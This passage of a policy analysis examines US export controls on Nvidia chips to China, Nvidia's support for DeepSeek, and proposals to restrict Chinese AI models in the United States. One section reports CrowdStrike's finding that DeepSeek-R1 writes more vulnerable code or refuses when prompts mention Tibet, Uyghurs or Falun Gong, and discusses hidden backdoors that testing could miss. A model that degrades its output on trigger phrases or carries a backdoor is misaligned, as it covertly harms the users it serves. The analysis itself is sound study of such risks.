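On the public evidence, Nvidia's support for DeepSeek probably did not break the rules at the time. The version of section 744.6 that BIS had published by May 2024 contained the same five categories of forbidden support. To break it by helping DeepSeek, Nvidia's staff would have had to know that their work might benefit Chinese military intelligence or a weapons programme. Moolenaar himself describes DeepSeek as an apparently civilian laboratory, which suggests they did not know this. The limits on support for chip plants did not apply because DeepSeek does not make chips. BIS did not issue its statement on AI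 training until the last month of the period Bloomberg gave for the communications, about five months after DeepSeek published V3.

The help could also have been unlawful if Nvidia's staff passed on unpublished information that BIS controlled. BIS had restricted the H800 since October 2023, so some of that information could have needed a licence even if DeepSeek had bought its chips lawfully.

Nvidia's engineers might also have known that some of DeepSeek's chips had reached it illegally. The regulations forbid anyone to proceed with a transaction knowing that a violation has occurred, and this can include servicing the goods involved. An engineer who knowingly tuned smuggled Blackwells could therefore break the law even if DeepSeek used them only for a shopping chatbot. Moolenaar did not accuse Nvidia of either offence, and the few fragments he quoted do not suggest one.

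BIS has been cautious about using its power over servicing. On 31 May 2026 it issued guidance on advanced chips for companies with Chinese parents. Holland & Knight (2026) reported that the guidance let "bona fide" data-centre operators who otherwise followed the regulations keep using and servicing their chips until further notice. BIS did not define "bona fide".

### Four ways to limit support

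No bill, published licence condition or detailed expert proposal from 2026 appears to specifically limit technical support for Chinese AI laboratories. Lawmakers were pressing for at least four chip-export bills in November, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). One would give Congress more power over exports, and another would make companies track their chips to prevent smuggling. BIS does not normally publish individual licences, so one could contain a condition on support that outsiders have not seen.

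The simplest design would be for BIS to approve sales of H200s on the condition that the exporter does not help the buyer train models on them. Our engineer could then not tune the library for a laboratory that had just bought H200s. BIS could do this without writing a new rule, and Nvidia would have a strong reason to comply because it would want the next licence. But a condition in new licences would not cover the roughly 879,000 chips that Commerce had approved for China by May 2026, unless BIS amended the earlier licences. Nor would a condition have affected DeepSeek's H800s if Nvidia sold them lawfully before October 2023, because those sales did not need a licence.

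BIS would also need to distinguish repair from tuning. Fixing a fault in the library that crashes a training run every few hours saves the laboratory a lot of computing time. A workable condition might allow any repair that Nvidia releases to all its customers but forbid work on a single customer's training run.

A list of barred customers would stop the engineer from helping particular laboratories, wherever their chips came from. The Entity List restricts only goods, software and technology, so an American could still advise a listed laboratory about public code. BIS could instead use section 744.6 to send Nvidia a notice naming DeepSeek. It can give such a notice orally if it follows up in writing within two working days. BIS would need grounds to think that the help could support military intelligence or one of the other listed uses. The State Department official's allegation in June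 2025 that DeepSeek had willingly supported military and intelligence operations might be enough.

Lists miss companies that look harmless, as DeepSeek did, and they depend on officials keeping them up to date. BIS added 143 entries to the Entity List between March and October 2025 but none in the first half of 2026, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026). A barred laboratory could also ask for help through a subsidiary. In September 2025, BIS tried to close that gap for its existing lists with a rule covering companies at least half owned by a listed one, but it later suspended the rule.

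The broadest rule would require Americans to get a licence before helping any Chinese laboratory train an advanced model. Like the 2022 rule on chip plants, it could apply even if an engineer knew of no military use. Its legal basis would be less secure than that of a licence condition. The law lets BIS control Americans' activities that relate to certain weapons and to foreign military, security or intelligence services, and a civilian laboratory is none of these. BIS would have to argue that helping to train any advanced Chinese model could support one of these uses. Its May 2025 finding about what access to chips could enable offers some support for that argument, but a court might require more evidence than the potential for such a use.

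Nvidia could still legally help under such a rule if BIS kept the exclusion for published material. The engineer could add the improvement to the next public version of the library, which the Chinese laboratory could then download. A Chinese engineer employed by a foreign subsidiary of Nvidia might also not be covered, because section 744.6 generally applies to American companies and their branches but not to subsidiaries incorporated abroad.

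The mildest option is to require reports. The engineer could tune the library, but Nvidia would have to tell BIS which laboratory had asked, how many chips it was using and what the work achieved. BIS took a similar approach in its November 2026 rule, which lets American companies receive advanced chips in five countries without a licence if the exporter files reports. Reports could have warned officials that an obscure laboratory was getting unusually good results from restricted chips, though they would not have stopped Nvidia from helping DeepSeek in 2024.

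| Design | Laboratory that buys H200s under a new licence | Laboratory that already owns H800s |
|---|---|---|
| Condition in the H200 licence | Engineer may not tune the library | No effect |
| List of barred customers | No effect unless BIS has named the laboratory | No effect unless BIS has named the laboratory |
| Licence for all help with AI training | Engineer needs a licence | Engineer needs a licence |
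| Reporting only | Engineer may do the work; Nvidia reports it | Engineer may do the work; Nvidia reports it |

A reporting requirement is the easiest of these options to justify now, because nobody outside Nvidia and its customers knows how much private help achieves. A licence condition on support would also be reasonable for the H200, since BIS already sets detailed terms for those sales and the rule does not mention support. Moolenaar's quotations provide too little evidence of what Nvidia's help achieved to justify requiring a licence for all help with AI training.

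### How much would a limit achieve?

The best argument for limiting support is that support makes every chip more useful. The H200 rule caps the number of chips and the performance of each one, but not how well buyers use them. If better software raised the output of 850,000 H200s by 10 percent, Chinese companies would gain the equivalent of 85,000 more chips. Nvidia's engineers also see the problems of many customers, so they could save a Chinese laboratory months of trial and error. BIS can withhold later shipments if a buyer breaks its promises, but it has no way to undo what the laboratory's staff have already learned.

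However, a ban would remove only the part of this gain that depends on private help, and that part may be small. DeepSeek reported writing its own training software and drew on Nvidia's public code. A laboratory with engineers this skilled would probably lose some time without Nvidia's private help but still get most of the improvement. A weaker laboratory would lose more, but it is less likely to produce a model that worries US officials.

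AI is also shortening the delay that a ban on technical support would cause. Ben Bajarin, who runs the research firm Creative Strategies, told Reuters in February 2026 that new coding tools were cutting the time it takes to make software run well on a chip "from months to weeks". Nvidia had shown a year earlier that DeepSeek's R1 could write working code for Nvidia's chips. If a laboratory can get much of an engineer's help from a model it already has, a ban on support from Nvidia's engineers achieves less each year.

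A ban might also help Huawei by weakening the "flywheel" that Nvidia gave as its reason for working with DeepSeek. If Nvidia could sell a chip in China but not help customers use it, Huawei could offer a slower chip with a team of engineers to make up some of the difference. This objection is weaker while Huawei cannot make enough good chips, because a laboratory that needs more computing power will probably accept an H200 without support.

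### DeepSeek gave V4 to Huawei first

DeepSeek had begun to favour Huawei even though the United States had not banned technical support. Two unnamed sources told Reuters in February 2026 that DeepSeek had withheld V4 from Nvidia and AMD before release, while giving Huawei and other Chinese suppliers several weeks' head start to adapt their software to the model. Nvidia and AMD declined to comment, and DeepSeek and Huawei did not respond.

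Reuters could not establish why DeepSeek did this. Bajarin thought it was probably part of a Chinese government effort to disadvantage American hardware and models in China. He expected little effect on Nvidia and AMD because most businesses do not run DeepSeek's models. Users had downloaded those models more than 75 million times from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, but many downloads come from people only trying them out.

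The episode weakens the claim that a ban would push Chinese laboratories towards Huawei, since DeepSeek moved that way while Nvidia was still free to help it. A ban could still push other laboratories to Huawei, and it would give Beijing a good argument for telling them to switch. Reporting would also have revealed little about V4, because Nvidia cannot report on a model that a customer keeps from it.

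DeepSeek apparently gave Huawei a head start on running the finished V4 model but still trained it on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The Trump administration official who said that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwells also told Reuters that the company might remove technical signs of this and say publicly that it had used Huawei's chips. Unemployment Labs later matched V4's weights to Blackwells. DeepSeek seems to have valued Nvidia's chips more than help from Nvidia's engineers, at least by 2026, so a limit on support alone would have hindered it little.

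## Should Chinese AI models be restricted inside the United States?

The power Moolenaar wanted the Commerce Department to use is well suited to banning AI services that send Americans' data to China. A ban on running downloaded Chinese models is harder to defend, and the coding experiment he cited is not enough to justify one. Either ban would come from OICTS, the BIS office that handles foreign technology used inside the United States. By early December 2026, the office had apparently proposed neither.

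### What OICTS can prohibit

The office's power comes from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president block dealings in foreign property after declaring a national emergency. Trump declared one over foreign technology in Executive Order 13873 in May 2019 and delegated the power to the Commerce Secretary. Before prohibiting a transaction, the Secretary must find that the technology comes from someone whom a foreign adversary owns, controls or has jurisdiction over (Federal Register, 2024). The Secretary must also find that it poses an undue risk of sabotage to American information technology, an undue risk of catastrophic effects on critical infrastructure or the digital economy, or another unacceptable risk to national security or Americans' safety.

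Chinese AI models fit these definitions easily. The regulations cover acquiring, importing, installing or using software. The Department of Commerce's *ICTS Transaction Review Rule* (2024) lists artificial intelligence among the covered technologies and counts electronic transmission as importing. Any company with headquarters in China qualifies as subject to a foreign adversary, so the department would not have to prove that Beijing directs DeepSeek or that DeepSeek intends harm.

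The Secretary can review a single product, after consulting other agencies and hearing from the companies involved, or write a rule for a whole class of technology. In *Another Misstep in U.S.-China Tech Security Policy*, Sherman (2026) counted only one use of each method by February 2026: a ban on the Russian security company Kaspersky in June 2024 and a rule on connected vehicles in January 2025.

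An exception in the law could limit its use against AI models. The Congressional Research Service (2023), writing about proposals to ban TikTok, noted that the supply-chain rule is subject to IEEPA's exceptions. One exception protects "informational materials", and Congress added it after the government seized magazines and books, according to another Congressional Research Service analysis (2023). Federal courts relied on it in 2020 when they blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. An American company running DeepSeek could argue that published model weights are informational materials too, but it is unclear whether a court would agree.

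### The rule on connected vehicles

Moolenaar asked for "sectoral rulemaking", and the vehicle rule is the only example so far. *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025), by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), describes how that rule developed. In March 2024, BIS published 35 questions and listed six vehicle systems it might regulate. It received 57 responses, which generally urged a narrower rule. In September, it proposed to cover only two systems, the one that connects a car to outside networks and the one that drives it automatically.

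BIS published the final rule in January 2025, ten and a half months after the process began. The rule bans Chinese and Russian software starting with model year 2027 and hardware starting with model year 2030 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Finalizes Rule to Secure Connected Vehicle Supply Chains*, 2025). If OICTS had started work on AI models on the day of Moolenaar's letter and moved at the same speed, it would have proposed a rule in late August 2026 and finished in mid-December.

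BIS reasoned that Chinese law can compel carmakers to help the security services, and that a car's connections could let those services take data or control the vehicle remotely. It did not rely on proof that Chinese cars had spied on anyone. The same reasoning applies to DeepSeek's own app, which the Select Committee says sends Americans' data to China, but not to DeepSeek's weights on an American company's servers, which need not connect to DeepSeek at all. Any danger would then have to come from the model itself, and Moolenaar's evidence for that was an experiment by the American security company CrowdStrike.

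### What CrowdStrike found

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports tests on the full version of DeepSeek-R1. The researchers ran the raw model themselves so that filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the results. They gave it 50 coding tasks with a general instruction saying it was a helpful assistant that generates code. They then added to the instruction who the code was for, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan.

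The researchers ran each of 50 tasks five times with each of 121 versions of the instruction, which gave 30,250 answers per model. A second AI model graded the security of the code. A person graded 85 of the answers as a check, and measured against those grades, the AI grader was 91 percent accurate at spotting vulnerable code.

When the prompt included no extra context, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 percent of the time. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate of severe flaws was 27.2 percent. That is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or about 43 percent in relative terms. CrowdStrike's "up to 50%", which Moolenaar quoted, is therefore a relative increase, and a generous rounding of the one example CrowdStrike gave in full.

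That example is weaker evidence than it looks. Each version of the instruction produced 250 answers, so 27.2 percent is 68 flawed answers, compared with about 48 if the baseline also had 250 answers. In a single comparison, chance would produce a gap that large roughly 3 percent of the time, so a few such gaps are likely among 120 comparisons. CrowdStrike did report statistically significant effects for Tibet, Uyghurs and the Falun Gong religious movement, and chance results would not be expected to fall on those subjects in particular. But it did not say whether it had adjusted for the number of comparisons. The example also changes both the type of system and the location, and CrowdStrike gave no rate for an industrial control system outside Tibet, so some of the increase may be unrelated to politics.

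The refusals are better evidence of political training. R1 declined to write code for Falun Gong in 45 percent of cases, while Western models almost always complied. Sometimes it worked out a detailed plan in its reasoning and then refused. No outside filter was in place, so that behaviour must come from the weights, and an American company that downloads the model gets it too.

### Accident or sabotage?

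CrowdStrike could not establish why the code got worse, but suggested that DeepSeek may have trained its models to comply with Chinese rules requiring AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". In the process, R1 may have learned to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with bad things, and so behaved badly in general when they appeared. This would be an example of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of behaviour has unintended effects on others. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had deliberately taught R1 to write insecure code.

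The flaws also look more like accidents than sabotage. In one example, R1 wrote secret values directly into the program, which a competent reviewer would notice, and the code was not valid PHP, the language it was meant to use. A saboteur would want working code with a hidden flaw that only the saboteur knows about. But CrowdStrike was not looking for hidden backdoors, so its results cannot rule them out.

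Moolenaar acknowledged that CrowdStrike did not know the cause, but his letter, published by the House Select Committee on China, went beyond its findings. He wrote that code for these groups was "consistently" more vulnerable, while CrowdStrike claimed only that it was less secure on average. He also warned of a risk "across American industries", but most American developers have no reason to mention Tibet in their instructions. CrowdStrike also tested the phrase "based in the USA" and did not name it among those that made the code worse. On this evidence, the Americans with the most reason to avoid R1 are Uyghur, Tibetan and Falun Gong organisations.

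Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican from Arkansas, made a broader claim in his own letter to Lutnick in July 2026. Citing the consulting firm Booz Allen, he wrote that Chinese models produce worse and more vulnerable code when the user is American (Cotton, 2026). If that result is correct, it supports Moolenaar's request much better than CrowdStrike's result does.

The US government has also tested Chinese models, though not always for this problem. In July 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute evaluated Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese start-up Moonshot. They found its cyber capabilities significantly below those of other frontier models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). This is somewhat reassuring about what attackers could do with Kimi, but a model that is poor at hacking can still write unsafe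 code for its users.

### Where a ban would work

*Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* (Uko, 2026) reported that downloadable weights could make a ban nearly impossible to enforce. Commerce cannot recall the copies of R1 already on American computers, and it would struggle to find a small model on a private machine. The largest models are harder to run privately. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so even at half a byte each its weights take up 1.4 terabytes, more than the memory of a server with eight H200s. Many businesses will rent such a model from a cloud company, which Commerce can regulate.

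| How an American company uses a Chinese model | Does its data reach the developer? | Could flaws in the model remain? | Could Commerce enforce a ban? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the developer's own app or service | Yes | Yes | Fairly easily |
| Through an American cloud company | Not if the host keeps it separate | Yes | Yes, through the host |
| On its own machines | Not normally | Yes | With difficulty |
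| Inside another company's product | Depends on the product | Yes, unless retraining removes them | Only if the maker discloses the model |

A ban on all four would be expensive because many American companies rely on these models. The three most used models in October 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). OpenRouter's customers may care more about price than most, so this does not show how widely Chinese models are used across the whole economy. But Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, and Anysphere built the model behind its coding tool Cursor on a version of Kimi. Airbnb said it ran its few Chinese models only through American providers, which kept its data separate. Moolenaar's reply to this general argument was that risks remain even when a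 company runs a model on its own infrastructure. That is true of flaws in the model, but not of the risk that data is sent to China.

A ban would also help the largest American AI companies. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). American companies also make open-weight models, such as Nvidia's Nemotron, but Axios described the powerful ones as limited compared with cheaper Chinese models. Nvidia has the opposite interest from the closed labs because it sells the chips that run open models. Its chief executive, Huang, said that excellent open-source models "should be used", according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*.

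### Testing models or banning them by origin

A rule based on nationality would not cover insecure code from non-Chinese models. In CrowdStrike's baseline tests, a smaller version of R1 wrote safer code than a Western model of the same size that did not reason before answering. A newer Western reasoning model did better than the full R1. A company that replaced a Chinese model with an older American one could therefore end up with more vulnerabilities in its code.

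A model's nationality is also hard to define once developers build on each other's work. The smaller R1 is a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers, and CrowdStrike found that its political biases were often more extreme than R1's. An American company could train Llama on the same answers and might pick up the same biases. Cursor, an American company, built its model by retraining a Chinese one. OICTS would have to decide how much retraining makes a model American.

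Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* argues for testing every model, whatever its origin, and allowing only those that pass onto the market. But testers find only what they think to look for. CrowdStrike said that political biases were fairly easy to anticipate, whereas a deliberate backdoor could respond to any phrase its designer chose. Cotton similarly wrote that audits of open-weight models provide only limited assurance. A ban by origin avoids this problem but excludes many models that have nothing wrong with them.

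Restricting downloaded Chinese models is worth the drawbacks for software in weapons or power grids, where one hidden flaw could be disastrous and buyers can afford an alternative. It is much harder to justify for a chatbot that answers questions about holiday bookings. An OICTS rule should therefore cover Chinese-hosted services and the most sensitive uses of downloaded models, and rely on testing for other uses.

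### Bans that already exist

Federal and state governments have mostly restricted their own use of Chinese models. The Pentagon bars its staff and contractors from using DeepSeek, and other federal agencies block it internally, according to Cotton. He wanted a government-wide ban on contractors' use of DeepSeek and other Chinese models. The governors of Texas, New York and Virginia barred DeepSeek from state government devices in early 2025. These measures do not stop private companies without government contracts from using DeepSeek.

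Federal restrictions also have gaps. AsiaOne reported that a US government website had used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed federal regulations. Baksh and Friedman (2025) reported in *House China panel proposes ban on federal agencies using artificial intelligence tech* that the Select Committee's leaders from both parties had introduced a bill in June 2025 to keep Chinese AI out of federal agencies. The bill included limited exceptions for research and counterterrorism, according to MarketBeat's *Bipartisan bill aims to block Chinese AI from federal agencies*.

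### What happened to the request

Moolenaar was asking for something the administration had already rejected. Axios reported in July that Commerce had circulated draft rules in the summer of 2025 that would have used its supply-chain powers against Chinese open-source models. Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked the rules. They also blocked a proposed executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches.

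His letter also reached OICTS at a bad time. After Trump and Xi agreed a trade truce in October 2025, the office's staff were told to "focus on Iran and Russia", according to The Standard's *Trump pauses China tech bans ahead of Xi summit*. The administration shelved several measures against Chinese technology, including a ban on Chinese electric trucks and buses. Sherman cited a report of 23 January 2026, five days before the letter, that the administration had pushed out two of the office's key officials.

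The release of Kimi K3 in July revived the idea of restrictions, but officials focused on distillation, or training a model on a larger one's outputs. They accused Moonshot of copying an Anthropic model this way, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and Entity List designations. A listing would serve Moolenaar's purpose less well than an OICTS rule because it would not stop Americans from downloading a company's models. The White House's framework for reviewing AI models, completed in August, did not cover open models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) described the question of Chinese models as "far from resolved".

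In July the eCFR, the online text of federal regulations, still listed connected vehicles as the only sector with its own OICTS rule. Reuters reported in November, in a story carried by AsiaOne, that officials had stopped short of restricting Chinese AI companies. The Treasury and the White House science office were instead discussing whether to make American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Moolenaar welcomed this as "an important step". Disclosure would not make the models' code safer, but it would let customers avoid companies that use the models and would show OICTS where the models are in use, which it would need to know to write a narrow rule.

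## How did Commerce and Nvidia respond, and were the safeguards tightened?

The Commerce Department tightened several controls on AI chips in the ten months after Moolenaar's letter, but it does not appear to have published the guidance he asked for. It negotiated the terms of H200 licences in private, told Congress that it screened buyers, and restricted exports to data centres that serve Chinese companies. None of the published measures would stop a military unit from downloading a model that a Chinese laboratory had trained on American chips. Few H200s reached mainland China, and from April the Chinese government seems to have been the main obstacle.

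### The first replies

The Commerce Department did not immediately comment when Reuters reported the letter on 28 January, and DeepSeek did not respond. Liu Pengyu, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, said China opposed attempts to "overstretch the concept of national security" and hoped the United States would help keep supply chains stable. Nvidia replied that China's military had plenty of domestic chips and that the administration's critics were helping foreign competitors.

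Moolenaar was an odd target for that last remark, since he had praised the H200 rule's safeguards. The remark does apply to his willingness to let enforcement end H200 sales altogether, because Huawei would then face less competition in China. But Nvidia did not say how a seller could find out that a customer's work would reach the military, which was the problem Moolenaar had described.

It is unclear whether Moolenaar received the briefing he wanted by 13 February, or any written answer. No briefing was announced, but the department could have held one privately. Lutnick and one of his senior officials testified to Congress in February, and their statements give a better idea of the department's position than anything it said about the letter.

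### The dispute over licence terms

Commerce needs the agreement of the Departments of State, Defense and Energy on the terms of an H200 licence. A former Commerce official explained the usual procedure to Reuters, in a story carried by The Standard. Commerce sends the other departments a pending licence with proposed conditions. Once they agree, it may send the conditions to the applicant, in this case Nvidia, and in effect ask whether the company accepts them. If the applicant suggests changes, the other departments must agree to those as well. A department that wants stricter terms can therefore delay a sale for weeks without formally opposing it.

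Tanna and Mishra (2026), in *Nvidia AI chip sales to China stalled by US security review*, summarised a Financial Times report of 3 February on the H200. According to the report, Commerce had finished its analysis, but the State Department wanted tougher restrictions to make it harder for China to use the chips against American security interests. Chinese companies were not placing orders until they knew whether they would get licences and on what terms. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, which did not specify the restrictions State wanted.

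A day later, Reuters reported that Nvidia had not agreed to the conditions for selling H200s to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. According to its source, the government had said about two weeks earlier that it would approve the licence. Among the conditions Nvidia had not accepted was the know-your-customer (KYC) requirement as then drafted, which was meant to keep the chips away from China's military. Nvidia said that it was only an intermediary and could not accept or reject conditions on its own, because its customers would have to comply with them. A spokesperson said that "KYC is not the issue" and that the conditions needed to be "commercially practical", or buyers would turn to foreign suppliers.

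Nvidia could support customer checks in principle and still object to this version. The H200 rule requires the exporter to certify facts about the buyer that often only the buyer knows. A stricter know-your-customer condition increases the risk that Nvidia is held responsible for a mistake or a lie by ByteDance. ByteDance might also be unable to promise full disclosure, even if it wanted the chips, because of China's secrecy rules on intelligence requests.

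Moolenaar considered rigorous enforcement essential even if it ended H200 exports to China, whereas Nvidia judged the conditions by whether sales could go ahead. If no Chinese company would accept a condition strong enough to keep the chips from the military, the Commerce Department would have to choose between rigorous enforcement and sales.

Lutnick took the stricter side in public. At a hearing on 10 February, he said that Commerce had worked out "very detailed" terms with the State Department and that Nvidia "must live with" them, according to Alper and Lawder in *Nvidia must live with guardrails around its AI chip sales to China*. But when asked whether he trusted the Chinese to respect the limits on using the chips, he deferred to Trump, saying that Trump and the secretary of state handled the relationship with China and that his department followed their lead. Moolenaar had put a similar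 question to him two weeks earlier.

The letter probably did not start this dispute. If Reuters' source was right, the government was ready to approve ByteDance's licence around 21 January, a week before Moolenaar wrote, and the H200 rule already included a know-your-customer condition. The letter may have helped officials who wanted tougher terms, but the Reuters reports on the negotiations do not mention it.

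Because BIS does not normally publish licences, outsiders cannot tell how the negotiations ended or whether any licence restricts what a buyer does with the models it trains. Commerce could have given Moolenaar part of what he wanted through unpublished licence terms. It could also have weakened the KYC condition to get Nvidia's agreement.

### Enforcement with limited staff

Moolenaar's case depended on enforcement. On 24 February, two weeks after Lutnick's hearing, David Peters, the assistant secretary for export enforcement, told a House subcommittee that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). His officers therefore had no licensed H200 deliveries to check. In his written testimony, Peters (2026) did not mention the H200 or the letter, but he wrote that the misuse of American technology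 "plainly outpace[s]" his office's resources, which were $87 million in the 2025 financial year.

Peters also asked Congress for higher fines. BIS can fine a company up to about $374,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher, for a breach of the 2018 export control act. IAPS's estimate of the H200 tariff implies a value of about $30,000 a chip, so the fixed amount is the higher limit only for sales of six chips or fewer. For a sale of 10,000 chips, worth $300 million, the fine could reach $600 million.

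For large H200 sales, the difficulty of imposing a fine is therefore a bigger weakness than its size. BIS would have to discover that a military unit was using the chips and then show that the exporter was at fault. By Moolenaar's own account of DeepSeek, Nvidia acted in good faith and had no public reason for suspicion, so BIS might have nobody to fine.

BIS was still short of staff in July. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs it, told a House committee that his enforcement unit was "overburdened", according to Legis1, a political news service. He asked for an extra $215 million, which would nearly double the bureau's budget to $450 million and pay for more than 300 new enforcement officers. More officers would make every condition in the H200 rule more credible, so this request did more for enforcement than further guidance would have. But the request depended on Congress, and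 Legis1 noted that BIS had not added anyone to the Entity List for eight months, so the H200 rule's ban on listed companies did not cover newly discovered military suppliers.

### A limit for each buyer

On 2 March Bloomberg's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026) reported that officials had discussed limiting each Chinese company to 75,000 H200s. Comparable chips from AMD, Nvidia's American competitor, would count towards the same limit. The cap would add to the H200 rule's limit on total sales and would stop one or two large companies from buying most of the supply.

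A limit per company reduces the damage from one wrong decision, since a buyer that secretly served the army could pass on no more chips than the limit allowed, but it doesn't help officials identify that buyer. The limit is also high compared with what DeepSeek needed, because 75,000 chips would fill more than 36 clusters the size of the one that trained V3. The cap therefore limited China's computing power, as Moolenaar had proposed in a different form in July 2025, but did not answer his January question about military access.

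In April Lutnick told senators that Nvidia had still not sold any H200s to Chinese companies, according to a second Reuters story in The Standard. He said the Chinese government was withholding permission because it wanted to keep investment in its own chip industry. In the same testimony he appeared to back away from restoring the affiliates rule in November. That rule extends export restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed company, and the administration had suspended it for a year as part of its trade truce with China.

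The affiliates rule would have partly addressed Moolenaar's concern about hidden military customers. Lutnick called it a "smart thing" to consider but described it as part of the balance of the trade agreement. He said Trump led on trade with China, along with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer. "I focus on the rest of the world," he added. His department had the legal power to grant Moolenaar's first request, but by his account he did not control the policy.

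### Which companies did Commerce approve?

By May the department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy H200s. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*, which relied on Reuters, named Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, the retailer JD.com, Lenovo and Foxconn. Each could buy up to 75,000 chips, from Nvidia or through an intermediary, so officials seem to have adopted the limit they discussed in March.

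An intermediary makes the end user harder to identify because the exporter must rely on what another seller says about its customer. Lenovo and Foxconn raise a similar problem, since both build servers that other companies use. The H200 rule's certificates cover the end user as well as the buyer, but they take more work to check when the chips pass through another company first.

Alibaba's approval is harder to explain. The Pentagon identified it as a Chinese military company in June, about a month after the approvals became public. That designation does not automatically make a company a military end user under the export rules, which use a different test. But Moolenaar had asked for measures that would reliably keep the military out, and the two departments' conclusions about Alibaba are difficult to reconcile. Tom's Hardware later reported on approved buyers with empty offices and links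 to sanctioned military suppliers, which is worse for the Commerce Department.

An application to supply DeepSeek would have been the clearest test. In early February, days after Moolenaar's letter, Reuters reported that Beijing had given DeepSeek, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba preliminary approval to import H200s. DeepSeek was not among the six buyers that Engadget named in May, and it is unclear whether Commerce ever granted a licence to supply it. A refusal would suggest that officials had learned from the case, while an approval would suggest that they thought the conditions were good enough or did not believe the State Department official who had accused DeepSeek of helping the military.

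### Screening and inspections

Kessler gave the closest thing to a public answer to Moolenaar's first request at the House hearing on 14 July. He confirmed for the first time that H200s had gone to China, but called the quantity very small. According to FDD, he also said that BIS had screened buyers on national-security grounds and refused to authorise some orders. Buyers had to accept inspections as a condition of sale.

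Inspections go beyond the published H200 rule, which relies heavily on the buyer's descriptions and promises. An inspector can count the chips, check that they are where the buyer said they would be, and perhaps ask for records of who has used them. This could catch a buyer that had passed its chips to an army laboratory or rented them to one under a false name. The prospect of a visit might also deter some dishonest buyers.

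Kessler did not say how the screening worked, how many orders BIS had refused, or whether any inspection had taken place. Even a thorough inspection would have missed the military use Moolenaar described, because army hospitals ran a downloaded model and the chips would have been where they were supposed to be.

The refusals are more encouraging, because they show that BIS was willing to turn down orders under case-by-case review even after the government had announced the sales as a policy. But nobody outside the government can tell whether it refused them because of suspected military ties, the cap on quantities or incomplete paperwork.

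### Chips that got as far as Hong Kong

Beijing did more than Washington to keep licensed chips out of mainland China. Engadget reported in May that approved companies had pulled back from buying after receiving guidance from the Chinese government. Officials wanted companies to use Chinese chips. They also reportedly feared that H200s contained hidden vulnerabilities, because every chip had to pass through the United States on the way to China, which let Washington collect its 25 percent.

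Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that the list of licensed buyers was growing in mid-July but deliveries remained negligible. China approved the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August. James (2026) wrote in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, more than the 75,000 reported in May, and that most had to stay outside the mainland. Those chips were probably meant for Hong Kong, which US export law treats as part of China.

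Reuters later reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong waiting to cross the border, while several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). The public figures on H200 sales are not very consistent. Converting the dollar amounts to chip counts at $30,000 a chip makes the differences easier to see.

| What officials or companies reported | Amount | Approximate number of chips |
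|---|---|---|
| Approvals for Nvidia and AMD chips, December 2025 to May 2026 | Reported as a number of chips | 879,000 |
| Value of H200 licences approved by July 2026 | $10 billion | 333,000 |
| Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026 | $2.4 billion | 80,000 |
| H200s stored in Hong Kong in November 2026 | Reported as a number of chips | 600,000 |

The third row is consistent with several companies receiving 10,000 chips each. The last row is much harder to explain, because 600,000 chips would be worth about $18 billion. Nvidia may have sold some of them through companies in other countries and recorded the revenue there, or it may still own them. Reuters' sources may also have overestimated the stock. The second figure comes from Kessler's hearing and may cover only some of the approvals in the first figure, which also includes AMD's chips.

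If the Hong Kong figure is even roughly right, it matters for Moolenaar's request because Commerce has already let those chips leave the United States, and Beijing's import policy is the main thing keeping them out of Chinese data centres. If Beijing changed that policy, the equivalent of nearly 300 V3 clusters could arrive in a short time, and BIS would have to rely on the staff Kessler described as overburdened to check how the buyers used them.

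On 17 November, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, to China. She did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent. Harvey Jones, the new chair, said that "national security dynamics" were causing major changes in Nvidia's market, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Weak demand could explain the halt just as well, since Beijing was holding back Chinese customers. The halt went further than anything Moolenaar had formally requested, but Nvidia chose it and can reverse it while the licences remain valid.

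### The May guidance on Chinese subsidiaries

BIS issued guidance on 31 May on advanced chips for companies with Chinese parents, but it was not what Moolenaar wanted. FDD wrote that the department had belatedly acknowledged a gap in its controls that month. The department had suspended the Biden administration's framework for AI exports in 2025, which allowed Chinese firms to buy high-end AI components without a licence for more than a year.

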